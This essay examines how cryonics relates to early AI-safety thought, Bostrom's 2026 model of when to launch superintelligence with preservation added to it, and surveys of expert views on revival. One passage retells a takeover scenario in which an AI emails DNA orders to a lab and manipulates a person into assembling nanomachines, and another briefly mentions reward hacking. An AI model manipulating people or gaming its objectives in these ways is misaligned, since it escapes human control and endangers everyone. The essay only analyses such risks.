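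Defenders of cryonics also said that every new member makes the practice look less odd and should eventually make it cheaper. Hanson has argued that signing up is for this reason a kind of charity. The critic replied that if cryonics would become much better once a tenth of Americans had joined, one more member brings that point closer by one part in thirty million, and that somebody who wanted to promote cryonics could probably recruit several people for the price of one preservation.

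A few people said that a contract relieved their fear of death and let them work better. That may be true, but a gym membership or a good interview suit can also help a person do more for the world, and hardly anyone counts those as donations. Several participants decided to treat cryonics the same way, as something to buy with the money people keep for themselves. It then competes with holidays and restaurant meals instead of malaria nets, which mostly removes both the objection that the money should go to charity and the claim that signing up is a good deed.

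One sceptic noted that people who justified cryonics as altruism always seemed to buy it for themselves, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if it were the best way to help. Someone replied that other cryonicists had helped pay for Kim Suozzi's preservation. Another reader said he intended to pay for someone else's membership, and two people later asked him whether he had.

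## What assumptions do cryonics and early AI safety share?

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both publicly supported cryonics and did more than anyone else to start the study of AI risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety back to the two of them, and credits a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their worries into a technical agenda. When the same people hold two unusual views, both views may rest on the same premises. Six premises are plausible candidates, and each can be tested by removing it and checking whether the case for cryonics still stands and whether the case for worrying about AI does.

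### Minds as patterns

The anthropologist Abou Farman, who has done fieldwork among people who hope to live forever, explains in *Transhumanism* (2022) that transhumanists believe the mind reduces to its biochemistry and, more fundamentally, to information. Hanson relied on this idea when he counted an upload as a survivor. Bostrom relied on something similar in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he estimated the human brain's processing power and asked when computers would match it. Merkle had already used the brain as a unit of computing power when he worked out what it would take to repair a brain.

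But Bostrom needed only the claim that a machine could do what a brain does, because a dangerous AI doesn't have to be conscious, resemble a brain, or be a particular person. Hanson also needed patternism, which many people reject while accepting that computers could match human intelligence.

Cryonicists who hope to have their original brain repaired don't need patternism either. In *Cryonics* (2017), Alexandre Erler called for a research programme based on biological survival, distinct from preserving brains for uploading. But every cryonicist needs to believe that memory and character depend on structures that last after the brain's activity stops. That is an ordinary view in neuroscience, so it hardly distinguishes cryonicists or AI-risk writers from other scientifically minded people.

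### From possible to inevitable

Drexler and Merkle argued that physics permits machines able to repair a frozen brain, and Drexler concluded that patients only had to wait. Yudkowsky also started from physics in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), where he wrote that physical law allows a brain a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

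Darwin, himself a cryonicist, attacked this habit of mind at length in *Cryonics and Technological Inevitability*. He argues that much of what is possible never happens, or happens very late. The Romans made canvas awnings for the Colosseum, were highly skilled with ropes and pulleys, and would have valued a weapon that could float over a city wall. They could have built hot-air balloons, but nobody did until the Montgolfier brothers in the eighteenth century. By about 80 BC, the Greek world had the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that modelled the motions of the sun and moon. Darwin compares its workmanship to that of the best sixteenth-century clocks, yet no industrial revolution followed it.

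Readers objected that the ancients lacked the scientific method, and that good ideas no longer die with a lone inventor. These replies work well against the ancient examples but less well against Darwin's modern ones. In 1974, Medtronic released a plutonium-powered pacemaker, and thirty years later the devices still worked in surviving patients. Darwin thinks similar batteries could have powered laptops if people had been responsible enough to handle them. So people can invent something, show that it works and still reject it.

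This is a serious problem for cryonicists, who need one particular technology before the storage organisations run out of money. AI-risk writers need to assume only a fair chance that somebody will build very capable AI, not that it is inevitable, and they can now point to the systems that companies are selling. Darwin gives them some support. He lists strong AI among the technologies that revival would require, and considers these technologies many times more dangerous than nuclear energy because no scarce isotope limits who can have them.

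### Long odds

Darwin was signed up with Alcor anyway. *Mike Darwin on the Less Wrong intelligentsia*, a LessWrong post, quotes his reason: however small the odds, "some chance is better than no chance at all". Taken literally, this would also justify buying any supposed immortality treatment, however unlikely it was to work. Hanson's version, which weighs a 5 per cent chance against a price, is easier to defend.

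In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complained that people dismissed cryonics as a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of heaven is worth a life of piety. He replied that Pascal's argument is bad because the probability is tiny and other gods might punish you for the same bet, not because the reward is huge. He didn't think either problem applied to cryonics.

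AI-risk writers face a similar accusation from the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the label "TESCREAL" for a group of movements that includes transhumanism and rationalism. Torres objects to Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh the certain deaths of many living people. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that no significant number of people have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI. People who worry about dangerous AI generally expect it long before 2100. The philosophers among them do discuss tiny chances of vast outcomes, but mostly as paradoxes they would like to escape.

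Brennan is right about what worries people, but each person may still have very little influence over a large risk. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent, the chance that one donor's $1,000 prevents it is minute, so the donor must multiply a tiny probability by an enormous outcome, much as a voter does in a national election. A cryonicist's payment, by contrast, largely determines whether they are preserved, and the uncertainty is about whether preservation will do them any good.

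### Experts who may be wrong

Few cryobiologists or doctors endorse cryonics, so people who sign up usually have to believe that the specialists are mistaken or haven't looked into it. Merkle leaned towards the second explanation. *More on anti-cryonics writing* (2010), a post by a blogger who had been collecting criticisms of cryonics, includes an email in which Merkle thanked him for asking the "critics" (Merkle's quotation marks) for their "actual technical criticism (if any)". The email implies that an outsider who reads the papers can see that the experts have no case.

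The same email makes this harder to believe. In it, Merkle recommended his published exchange with David Pegg, a cryobiologist he had asked to review an early copy of his paper. Fahy had also criticised that paper in detail. Scientists also gain very little by writing a long refutation of something that only a few thousand people have signed up for. *On the unpopularity of cryonics* quotes a passage in which Darwin writes that cryonics fails the "credibility sniff test" because many of its critical assumptions may be incorrect, and he accepts this as a valid reason to refuse any costly procedure. People who rely on a sniff test aren't necessarily making a mistake, even though it isn't a technical argument.

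Yudkowsky was in much the same position on AI in the 2000s, when few AI researchers took the danger seriously. Brennan writes that many experts in the field now fear building extraordinarily powerful systems without knowing how to make them do what we want. Someone who always defers to specialists can therefore worry about AI today, but still has no reason to sign up for cryonics.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for seeing the problem early. "The Correct Contrarian Cluster" implies that his success should also make us more confident in his other unpopular opinions, including his opinion of cryonics. But we should be only slightly more confident, because one correct judgment is a small sample, and someone can be right about AI without knowing what ice and cryoprotectants do to a brain.

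### Death

In Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a kingdom feeds thousands of people a day to a dragon, which stands for ageing, while its wise men say this is natural. Yudkowsky was just as angry about death, and both men were writing about AI risk in the same years, so the same temperament seems to lie behind their opposition to death and their concern about AI.

Neither cause needs such a strong premise. Biostasis' *Cryonics and transhumanism*, an essay attributed to Aschwin de Wolf, a former editor of Alcor's magazine, observes that some people choose cryonics because they doubt our present definition of death, not because they want to be immortal. A 50-year-old woman with cancer might only want a cure that her doctors don't have yet, and be content to die at 90. Someone who doesn't consider a natural death at 90 tragic can still object to everyone dying at once.

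Many AI-risk writers also worry about the loss of future people. Torres explains in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, think the worst thing about extinction would be that trillions of people never came to exist. Cryonicists want to bring particular people back, while a strict longtermist might be equally happy with new ones.

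### A machine that can do almost anything

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom listed technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, including weapons able to disarm a nuclear power, an end to ageing, uploading and the reanimation of cryonics patients. The same premise supports both hopes for revival and fears about AI, since a machine clever enough to rebuild a frozen brain might also be clever enough to take over.

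Yudkowsky's 2008 paper shows how directly the idea passed from one subject to the other. One of its scenarios follows Drexler's route from proteins to assemblers, with an AI in place of the engineers. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes molecules to order, and persuades somebody to mix the contents of the vials that arrive. The proteins form a crude machine, which builds better machines.

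Cryonicists made their case for decades without assuming superintelligence, and they still can. The Biostasis essay points out that someone can expect cell repair to take a very long time and still strongly advocate cryonics. People who worry about AI don't need to assume an all-powerful machine either, only one capable enough to escape our control. One of the five topics in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and quite simple systems do this. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the view that the whole field is a branch of safety engineering. The paper finds that view too narrow, but an engineer could hold it without any opinion about immortality.

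AI is now a major consideration, though, for people planning their own preservation. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, a LessWrong post, asks readers to imagine dying "on the eve of the singularity", narrowly missing near-immortality in utopia.

### Where they come apart

People can worry about AI without believing in cryonic revival. Someone who thinks freezing destroys the brain can still accept that companies may build machines they can't control.

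Cryonicists need the future to go well, so strong pessimism about AI is a reason not to bother with cryonics. In 2008 Yudkowsky told readers that a future able to revive them would probably be worth living in. Truthdig quotes his later prediction that an AI built under anything like present conditions would kill "literally everyone on Earth". If he is right and those conditions don't change, his own cryonics contract will not get him revived. For a reader who gives civilisation only a one-in-ten chance of surviving, the typical LessWrong estimate for cryonics falls to 1 per cent, well below Hanson's threshold.

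A commenter on the LessWrong post about Darwin asked whether a donor would save more people by promoting cryonics or by preventing malaria. He assumed that a child saved from malaria might live to see AI end ageing. If advanced AI goes badly, the child doesn't get an enormously long life and the cryonics patient doesn't get revived, so this risk hardly affects the choice. He preferred fighting malaria because it was cheaper and because living people can look after themselves, whereas frozen ones depend on an organisation that may fail.

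Frozen patients are also far more fragile than humanity. AI-risk writers are mainly concerned with disasters from which humanity would never recover. Darwin told LessWrong's readers to expect a pandemic that would kill 30 to 50 per cent of the population, and thought that most or all cryonics patients would be lost in it. He claimed that no expert doubted this, but an epidemiologist in the comments disagreed, having taken part in several official exercises without seeing any such consensus. In one internal report, the estimate was about one severe natural pandemic every 55 years, but "severe" meant more than 10,000 deaths in one country. Darwin's forecast was almost certainly too gloomy. Even so, if a disaster stopped liquid nitrogen deliveries for long enough to empty the tanks, the patients would be lost, though humanity could recover.

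### One family tree?

"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru treat these as one tradition and argue that it explains much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do whatever people can. They trace the values behind this goal to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They think that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

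There is a good case that cryonics and early AI safety share ancestry, at least in the people involved. The same names appear on the Extropian list, on LessWrong and at the first AI-risk institutes. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* describes an event held by the transhumanist group Terasem that brought together Marvin Minsky, Max More of Alcor and Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute. Brennan dislikes the label but agrees that people in Silicon Valley who quarrel about AI often share unspoken premises, such as that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon be very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in choosing leaders by voting.

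The label is much too loose to describe what people believe. Torres applies it to anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements, so it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls developing it a moral obligation. It would also cover Hanson, who is largely sceptical about AI risk. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these ideas as if they accepted them all, when it isn't unusual for an effective altruist to worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

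Torres points out that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom once sent the Extropian list a racist message about the intelligence of Black people. He later apologised for using a slur but, according to Torres, did not take back the claim. In one paper he also listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, though he added that other developments should make the issue moot before it has much effect. These are fair reasons to be wary of what some of these people believe about race and intelligence.

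Eugenics has very little to do with cryonics. Eugenicists wanted to control who was born so that better people would replace the present ones, whereas cryonicists want to save the present ones, most of whom are old or ill when they are frozen. J. R. Molloy was arguing against cryonics when he told the Extropians to spend their money on creating better people. In the Truthdig article, cryonics is mostly a colourful detail. Torres mentions Bostrom's arrangement with Alcor and writes that Sam Altman "signed up" with Nectome, where he had in fact paid a refundable deposit.

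Bostrom traces transhumanism to a more flattering source, the rational humanism of the Enlightenment. He quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, who speculated that medicine might greatly extend human life. Bostrom is himself a transhumanist, so we should expect him to choose respectable predecessors. But his history is compatible with the one involving eugenics, because Condorcet and the eugenicists both thought that science could improve human beings.

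Whichever history is right, it can't settle whether AI is dangerous. If Yudkowsky's argument contains a mistake, a critic can find it without knowing which mailing list he joined as a teenager. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, such as whether AI might wipe us out within 30 years. Someone who doesn't believe that it might will worry more about climate change. Origins do matter when we count opinions, because agreement among a dozen friends is weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen strangers. This was a good reason to doubt AI risk in 2005, but it is much weaker now that researchers with no tie to the Extropians share the concern.

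Some critics use AI safety's intellectual history to explain what the field leaves out. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts Gebru and Torres's history and argues that a field with these roots was never likely to consider anti-Black racism catastrophic enough to address. It adds that the field's idea of catastrophe has shaped the safety policies of the leading AI developers, which anyone can check by reading them. If those policies ignore discrimination, that is a fair objection to them regardless of the field's history.

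### A secular religion?

Torres also calls the whole tradition "a new, secular religion". In this account, AGI takes the place of God, or of a demon if it turns on us, and Alcor provides the resurrection. Eurozine's *Life after death* describes people discussing nanotechnology in the reverential tones of a cathedral. In his book *To Be a Machine* (2017), the journalist Mark O'Connell compares the Singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. Los Angeles Review of Books' *To Be a Machine by Mark O’Connell* finds only one real likeness between the two, that both promise some form of immortality, and does not consider it very revealing.

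IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* argues that believers in the Singularity predict fabulous advances "in a period so conveniently short" that they can hope for everlasting life themselves. Ray Kurzweil fits this description. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his forecasts, he expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029, and expects people to merge with it by 2045, the year he would turn 97. A convenient forecast can still be correct, and his 2029 forecast looks much less outlandish now than when he made it.

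The complaint fits cryonicists much less well, because they pay for preservation in case the technology arrives too late for them. It fits Yudkowsky least, because he expects AI to arrive soon but also to kill everyone.

Farman's *Speculative Matter* groups cryonics, research on ageing and artificial intelligence together as three strategies for immortality. In *On Not Dying*, he uses their followers to explore tensions within secularism, rather than treating them as believers in disguise. One such tension might be that secular people tend to regard death as final and natural, yet expect medicine to keep postponing it and have no agreed point at which it should stop. On this reading, cryonicists take a common secular attitude unusually far by asking for one more postponement, and others may find it hard to say exactly where they went wrong.

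Critics who call cryonics a faith usually mean that its followers believe without evidence. Practical Ethics reports that this annoys many cryonicists, who consider their views wholly scientific. The post also points out that even a scientific person can only guess whether the storage companies will last and whether anybody will want to revive the patients. Some enthusiasts surely hold such guesses with more confidence than they can justify, which makes their belief more like faith. But the typical LessWrong respondent put the chance of revival at about 10 per cent, far less confidence than religious faith usually involves.

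Brennan doesn't mind the word "religion". Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and Brennan is in favour of religion if that counts as one.

### Cryonicists who wanted out

Some people in cryonics thought transhumanism had done them real harm. Stephen Bridge, a former president of Alcor, argued this in *Has Cryonics Taken the Wrong Path?* (2006) through the story of a college friend, Doug Crichlow. In 1967, when they were students in Indiana, a funeral home's hearse took an injured driver to hospital without oxygen or anyone trained to help. Crichlow, who was obsessed with emergencies, bought an ambulance on credit with fellow students, and they started going to accidents. By 2006, paramedics were everywhere, but cryonics still looked like a cult to many people.

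Bridge grants that the main reason is obvious, since ambulance crews can point to survivors. But he also blames the company cryonicists kept, and writes that the idea of cryonics as rescue medicine disappeared into "a fog of transhumanist evangelism". Crichlow was a moderate Republican and a Christian who kept politics and religion out of his ambulance work. The leading cryonicists were mostly atheists, libertarians and other outsiders, and many of them told the public that human beings would soon turn into something else. At parties, Mike Darwin liked to shock people with talk of blue fur and working wings, and Keith Henson described sending ten thousand copies of himself to explore the galaxy. Bridge watched some guests move closer and just as many leave the room.

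Bridge thought the belief in almost unlimited future technology had practical consequences. In forty years, perhaps a dozen people with a deep scientific understanding of cryonics had committed themselves to its research or rescue work, and only three of them had started out in physical medicine. He also suspected that staff tolerated mistakes because they expected "our friends in the future" to take care of everything. If he was right, the belief put off strangers and also gave the people doing the preservations an excuse for doing them badly.

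Bridge isn't entirely convinced by his own argument, however. Futurism was part of what attracted him to cryonics, and he admits that a more medical movement might never have recruited him. When Alcor made a film for a mainstream audience, a young friend of his found it less interesting than having lunch with a real cryonicist. Cryonics might have become respectable without the futurists, or it might have lost all the people who practised it.

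The Biostasis essay is less tentative. It calls the association with transhumanism "unfortunate" and complains that cryonicists are rarely invited to speak outside the "Transhumanism-Singularity Industrial Complex". It also quotes the scientist Richard Jones, who accused Kurzweil of turning vague possibilities into near-certain outcomes. The essay warns that people who see through such promises may dismiss cryonics too.

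Darwin instead criticized complacency about the future, which he had found among cryonicists of every kind. He agreed with LessWrong's writers that signing up was better than not, but called it "a small, but wholly inadequate step in the right direction". He thought most members wanted to be customers who paid their premiums and trusted somebody else to look after the rest. He wanted them to face how poor the procedures were and work to improve them, but he predicted that most younger cryonicists would ignore him.

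Alcor eventually took up Bridge's message. Max More, who had founded the Extropians, was Alcor's chief executive when O'Connell visited for his book. He told O'Connell that cryonics is "really just an extension of emergency medicine", according to The Millions' *Mark O’Connell Doesn’t Want to Be a Cyborg*.

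## Does cryonics weaken the case for rushing to superintelligence?

Someone who expects to die before medicine can cure ageing has a personal reason to want superintelligence soon, even if building it quickly is dangerous, because it could find a cure while they are still alive. Cryonics weakens this reason if it has a credible chance of working, because a preserved patient can wait for the cure. The argument goes back at least to 1985, when Drexler made a version of it about nanotechnology.

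### Reasons for patience

In 1982, IBM researchers in Zurich built a microscope whose needle they could position to within a fraction of an atom's width. Drexler told his audience at Lake Tahoe that he had seen it as a possible short cut to assemblers and had therefore "said nothing about it". He felt able to keep quiet because people who understood that nanotechnology would one day repair frozen tissue could sign up for cryonics straight away, so it could save lives before anyone built it. The same technology might produce programmable germs and systems for controlling minds, and he thought his listeners would live longer if those came later.

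When someone asked him to elaborate, he said he didn't want to stop the technology. He thought it was inevitable, barring worldwide devastation or a totalitarian state, and he didn't want "less pleasant governments" to get there first. He wanted time to design safeguards and build institutions that could cope with such a concentration of power. Cryonics removed one motive for haste but not the rivalry between states, which he expected to lead to an effort as urgent as the Manhattan Project.

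LessWrong readers had a similar argument about AI in January 2010, in the comments on *That Magical Click*. One wrote that cryonics forces people to care about the future and so gives them a reason to fund work on existential risk. Another objected that it would also give them a reason to hurry superintelligence, so that it arrived before they died. Others pointed out that this was backwards, since the people who need superintelligence within their lifetimes are the ones without a cryonics contract. The objector conceded the point.

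The objector then argued that persuading people to sign up requires explaining the Singularity to them and appealing to their wish to survive. This would bring self-interested people into a field that needs altruists, and governments and tycoons could easily control them with threats. But recruiting people doesn't require explaining the Singularity, since cryonicists did it for decades without mentioning superintelligence. To support the claim about threats, the objector offered only the generalization that scientists tend to give in to bullies.

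Someone in the thread made a more important point in passing. People alive now are a tiny fraction of everyone who might ever live, so anyone who counts future generations should be cautious about AI whether or not cryonics works. Cryonics can change the answer only for people who care mostly about those already alive.

### Bostrom's gamble

In the February working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk such people should accept. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway, and applies it to those alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, in this case ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

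In his simplest case, the world either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, he gives the average person about 40 more years. (Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference.) With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching gives people more years on average when

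(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If people could expect 60 more years with superintelligence and 40 without it, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But he assumes that any launch that doesn't kill everyone gives everyone near-perfect health. A superintelligence might spare humanity but leave most people without the treatment, for example because a small group controlled it.

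Bostrom then considers when to launch, since delay may let safety research reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is a little over nine years. If safety research achieves nothing, waiting has no benefit, and existing people do better with an immediate launch even at a risk of 95 per cent. These results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they discount it by 3 per cent a year and safety does not improve, a 50 per cent risk is enough reason never to launch. For many parameter settings, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

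*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shocked some readers who knew Bostrom as the philosopher who had argued that future generations matter enormously. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper counts only people alive today. Bostrom says so openly, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown whatever readers conclude. The LessWrong version opens with a warning that it leaves out other important factors, and adds that the planned companion analysis might never get done. In the comments, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as if he did, he agreed that this was plausible. Häggström is probably right about how people will use the paper, though Bostrom hasn't hidden its limits.

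Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what existing people want. Many of them care about future generations, and he expects that most would be baffled by an offer of a chance to live to 1,000 in exchange for even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A defender of Bostrom could reply that nobody has consented to the deaths a delay would cause. But a delay leaves people with roughly the lives they already expected, whereas a launch could kill people who would have refused the gamble.

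A LessWrong reader illustrated the problem using a footnote in which Bostrom allows x to be the share of humanity that a launch would kill. If a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years per person. That is above the 40-year baseline, so the simple model favours launching, though hardly anyone would accept this as a reason to do so.

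Cryonics doesn't raise the same consent problem, because people who sign up are risking their own money and remains, and nobody else has to take part.

### Adding preservation to the calculation

Bostrom left cryonics out of his model, although he has reportedly signed up with Alcor. Cryonics is easy to add to his simplest case. The calculation below does this, but it is not from his published work.

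Suppose that everyone has arranged to be preserved, and let q be the chance that preservation leads to revival. Let L be life expectancy after a successful launch, and suppose that a revived patient also gets L years. If the world never launches, the average person gets 40 years and then a chance q of L more, which comes to 40 + qL. If it launches immediately, the average person gets (1 − x)L. Launching is better when

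(1 − x)L > 40 + qL

which rearranges to

x < 1 − 40/L − q.

Every percentage point of q therefore takes a percentage point off the acceptable risk. With L = 1,400, the limits are as follows.

| Chance that preservation leads to revival (q) | Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 25% | 72% |
| 50% | 47% |

A 72 per cent chance of killing everyone is still an extraordinary risk to accept. On these assumptions, a person who cared only about years of life would not be cautious by ordinary standards unless preservation were very reliable.

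The calculation assumes that a catastrophe would destroy the patients along with everyone else, that nobody needs preservation after a successful launch, and that a year of life is worth the same whenever it comes. It also assumes that somebody revives the patients in a world where superintelligence is never built. Merkle's repair machines might revive them, if human engineers can build the machines unaided. If revival requires a superintelligence, q would be zero in that world, and the limit would return to 97 per cent.

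It is more realistic to suppose that the world eventually launches superintelligence, and that people who die before then have a 25 per cent chance of revival if the launch succeeds. Adding this assumption to Bostrom's basic timing model, with everything else unchanged, can lengthen the best delay and so give safety research more time. When the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay increases from eight months to a little over three years. When it starts at 50 per cent, the delay increases from about nine years to about twelve. At a starting risk of 5 per cent, it would still be best to launch immediately.

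All of this assumes that everyone has signed up, but only about 4,200 of the more than eight billion people alive have. Even if each of them had a one in four chance of revival, the average q for humanity would be about one in eight million, and the limit would still round to 97 per cent. A government deciding for everybody would have to use that average, although a member deciding only for themselves can use their own q.

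The averages also don't show how much the risk of waiting depends on age. A healthy 30-year-old who waits ten years for safer AI will very probably still be alive, but a 90-year-old probably won't be. The oldest people therefore have the strongest personal reason to hurry, but they would also benefit most from reliable preservation.

### What the experts were asked

The best evidence of expert opinion comes from two surveys by a group that includes the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston of Monash University, though neither measured q.

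*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about an imagined animal brain, successfully preserved by a combination of chemical fixation and deep cold. Their median estimate of the probability that the brain would retain enough information to decode, in theory, at least some long-term memories was 41 per cent. The median was 40 per cent for whether the brain's structure would be enough to create an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. This rose to 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded the electrical activity of the animal's brain cells while it was alive.

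The 41 per cent is a poor summary of neuroscientists' views, because the answers cluster around 10 and 75 per cent. Specialists in memory gave a median of 30 per cent and the other neuroscientists 50 per cent, though only 33 specialists responded and the difference could be due to chance. The team got replies from only 12 per cent of the specialists it reached and 7 per cent of the others. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have particularly attracted enthusiasts for preservation.

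Respondents also estimated when a human brain would first be emulated, and their median answer was around 2125. If that estimate is right, and nobody builds a superintelligence to speed things up, a patient preserved today who hopes to be uploaded will wait about a century.

The second survey, reported in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026), asked 334 American physicians in October 2025 to consider a patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies showed that the patient's brain was intact down to the synapses, with its important molecules still in place. The physicians estimated the chance that the brain retained a significant amount of the information needed for memory and personality, so that revival might be technologically possible, even if only in the distant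 future. Their median estimate was 25.5 per cent.

So the question was whether the information survives when preservation goes well, not whether anybody will revive the patient. When asked separately how plausible it was that preservation could allow some form of revival, 28 per cent of the physicians said somewhat or very plausible and 47 per cent said somewhat or very implausible. The Cryonics Society nevertheless reports that doctors gave "a median 25% chance of eventual revival".

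To get q, we would multiply 25.5 per cent by the chances that a team reaches the patient in time and carries out the procedure well, that the storage lasts, that somebody develops a way to revive patients, and that somebody chooses to use it. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, q would be about 6 per cent and the acceptable risk about 91 per cent. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, but a q of 6 per cent is not far from the 10 per cent that LessWrong readers typically give, and their question also excludes catastrophes.

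The researchers have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book calling for the abolition of death. But they published the exact wording of their questions, which shows that the 25.5 per cent isn't an estimate of revival.

### Would preservation slow anyone down?

Zeleznikow-Johnston used both surveys in a 2026 essay that presents brain preservation as a way to reduce existential risk. If superintelligence could cure most disease, bringing it forward by a year might save more than 60 million people. This makes "people are dying" a powerful answer to anyone who wants to slow AI development. He argues that large risks look acceptable mainly because the alternative is certain death, and that they would look much less so if dying people had a plausible way to reach future medicine.

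He doesn't think fear of death is the main motive of the heads of AI companies. Most of them are middle-aged and can expect decades of ordinary life, so he finds money and power more plausible motives. He worries instead about the argument they could make in public. This concession is sensible, but it limits what preservation can do, because a company racing for money would keep racing after it lost its best excuse, much as Drexler's rival governments would have done. Losing the excuse might still matter to legislators deciding whether to restrain the company.

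He also finds it odd to expect superintelligence to have almost unlimited power over biology yet think a well-preserved brain is beyond saving. This is a good reply to people who expect AI to reverse ageing but laugh at cryonics. But it applies only to brains that have kept the information, and most people die without a preservation team nearby.

He complains that Bostrom dismissed preservation and uploading as "arcane" while treating superintelligence as mundane. That is a little unfair, since Bostrom's list of arcane subjects includes aliens, theology and simulation theory but not cryonics, and he sets uploading aside as a more radical possibility that his argument doesn't need. On LessWrong, after the paper came out, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would lengthen the delay that is best for existing people, and said that progress in longevity medicine would be better still. He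 thinks there is a decent chance that preservation has been good enough for decades, but hardly anyone has taken it up, and he considers the social obstacles formidable, partly because patients would be cut off from the life they know.

Bostrom thinks people would be more willing to take longevity drugs than to sign up for cryonics, and that AI systems short of superintelligence might help to develop such drugs. He sees this as a further reason to delay any pause as long as possible. He also notes that people who wait remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If they could somehow be safe both as individuals and as a civilisation, he thinks a person-affecting view would favour much slower and more cautious development of AI.

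The two men agree on the direction of the effect but disagree about how much to expect from it. The record supports Bostrom, because some sixty years of advocacy have produced only a few thousand members. Zeleznikow-Johnston answers that a negligible fraction of the investment going into AI could make preservation cheap, well tested and widely available. Nobody has tried that, so the record doesn't refute him. But many people who already approve of cryonics still don't sign up, and more money would remove only some of their reasons.

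A long pause would also make preservation less likely to work. If a storage organisation had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of failing during a fifty-year delay. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, which Nectome paid its author to write, offers a partial solution. It claims that chemically fixed patients could be kept indefinitely at temperatures found in Arctic permafrost, so they might outlast the storage organisation and its electricity supply. The essay also briefly makes Zeleznikow-Johnston's argument, describing cryonics as a "more wholesome alternative" for people who see superintelligence as the only way to save themselves.

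### When the future arrives too soon

People who expect superintelligence within a few years may see little point in signing up for cryonics. The LessWrong post *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* suggests that some rationalists still recommend it out of habit. The post notes that Yudkowsky became quieter about cryonics as he came to think doom more likely. Its author had expected others to change their minds publicly, but hadn't seen it happen.

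One reader had written a script to calculate the costs and benefits of signing up for cryonics. When he changed the date at which medicine overcomes ageing to 2030, signing up was not worth the money at any age. This makes sense for the young, because a healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.3 per cent chance of dying in the next four years. With the script's 5 per cent chance of revival, a contract would save about one such person in 7,000. The result is harder to accept for a 90-year-old, who could easily die before 2030.

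A high risk of catastrophe counts against signing up as well, but another reader pointed out that short timelines help cryonics, because the storage organisations would not have to last nearly as long. Superintelligence in five years, if it goes well, is encouraging for someone who will die tomorrow. Short timelines make a young person less likely to need a contract, but they improve the chance of revival for one who does.

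Another argument was that someone who doubts there will be a future to retire into has less reason to save, so cryonics costs them less in real terms. The reply was that such a person would do better to spend the savings on a holiday. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* accepts that preservation would be nearly worthless if doom were certain, but adds that the same is true of going to school or writing a novel. Its better argument is that even if the young can count on living to see the cures, their parents and grandparents may not.

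Nobody seems to have measured whether forecasts about AI have changed how many people sign up.

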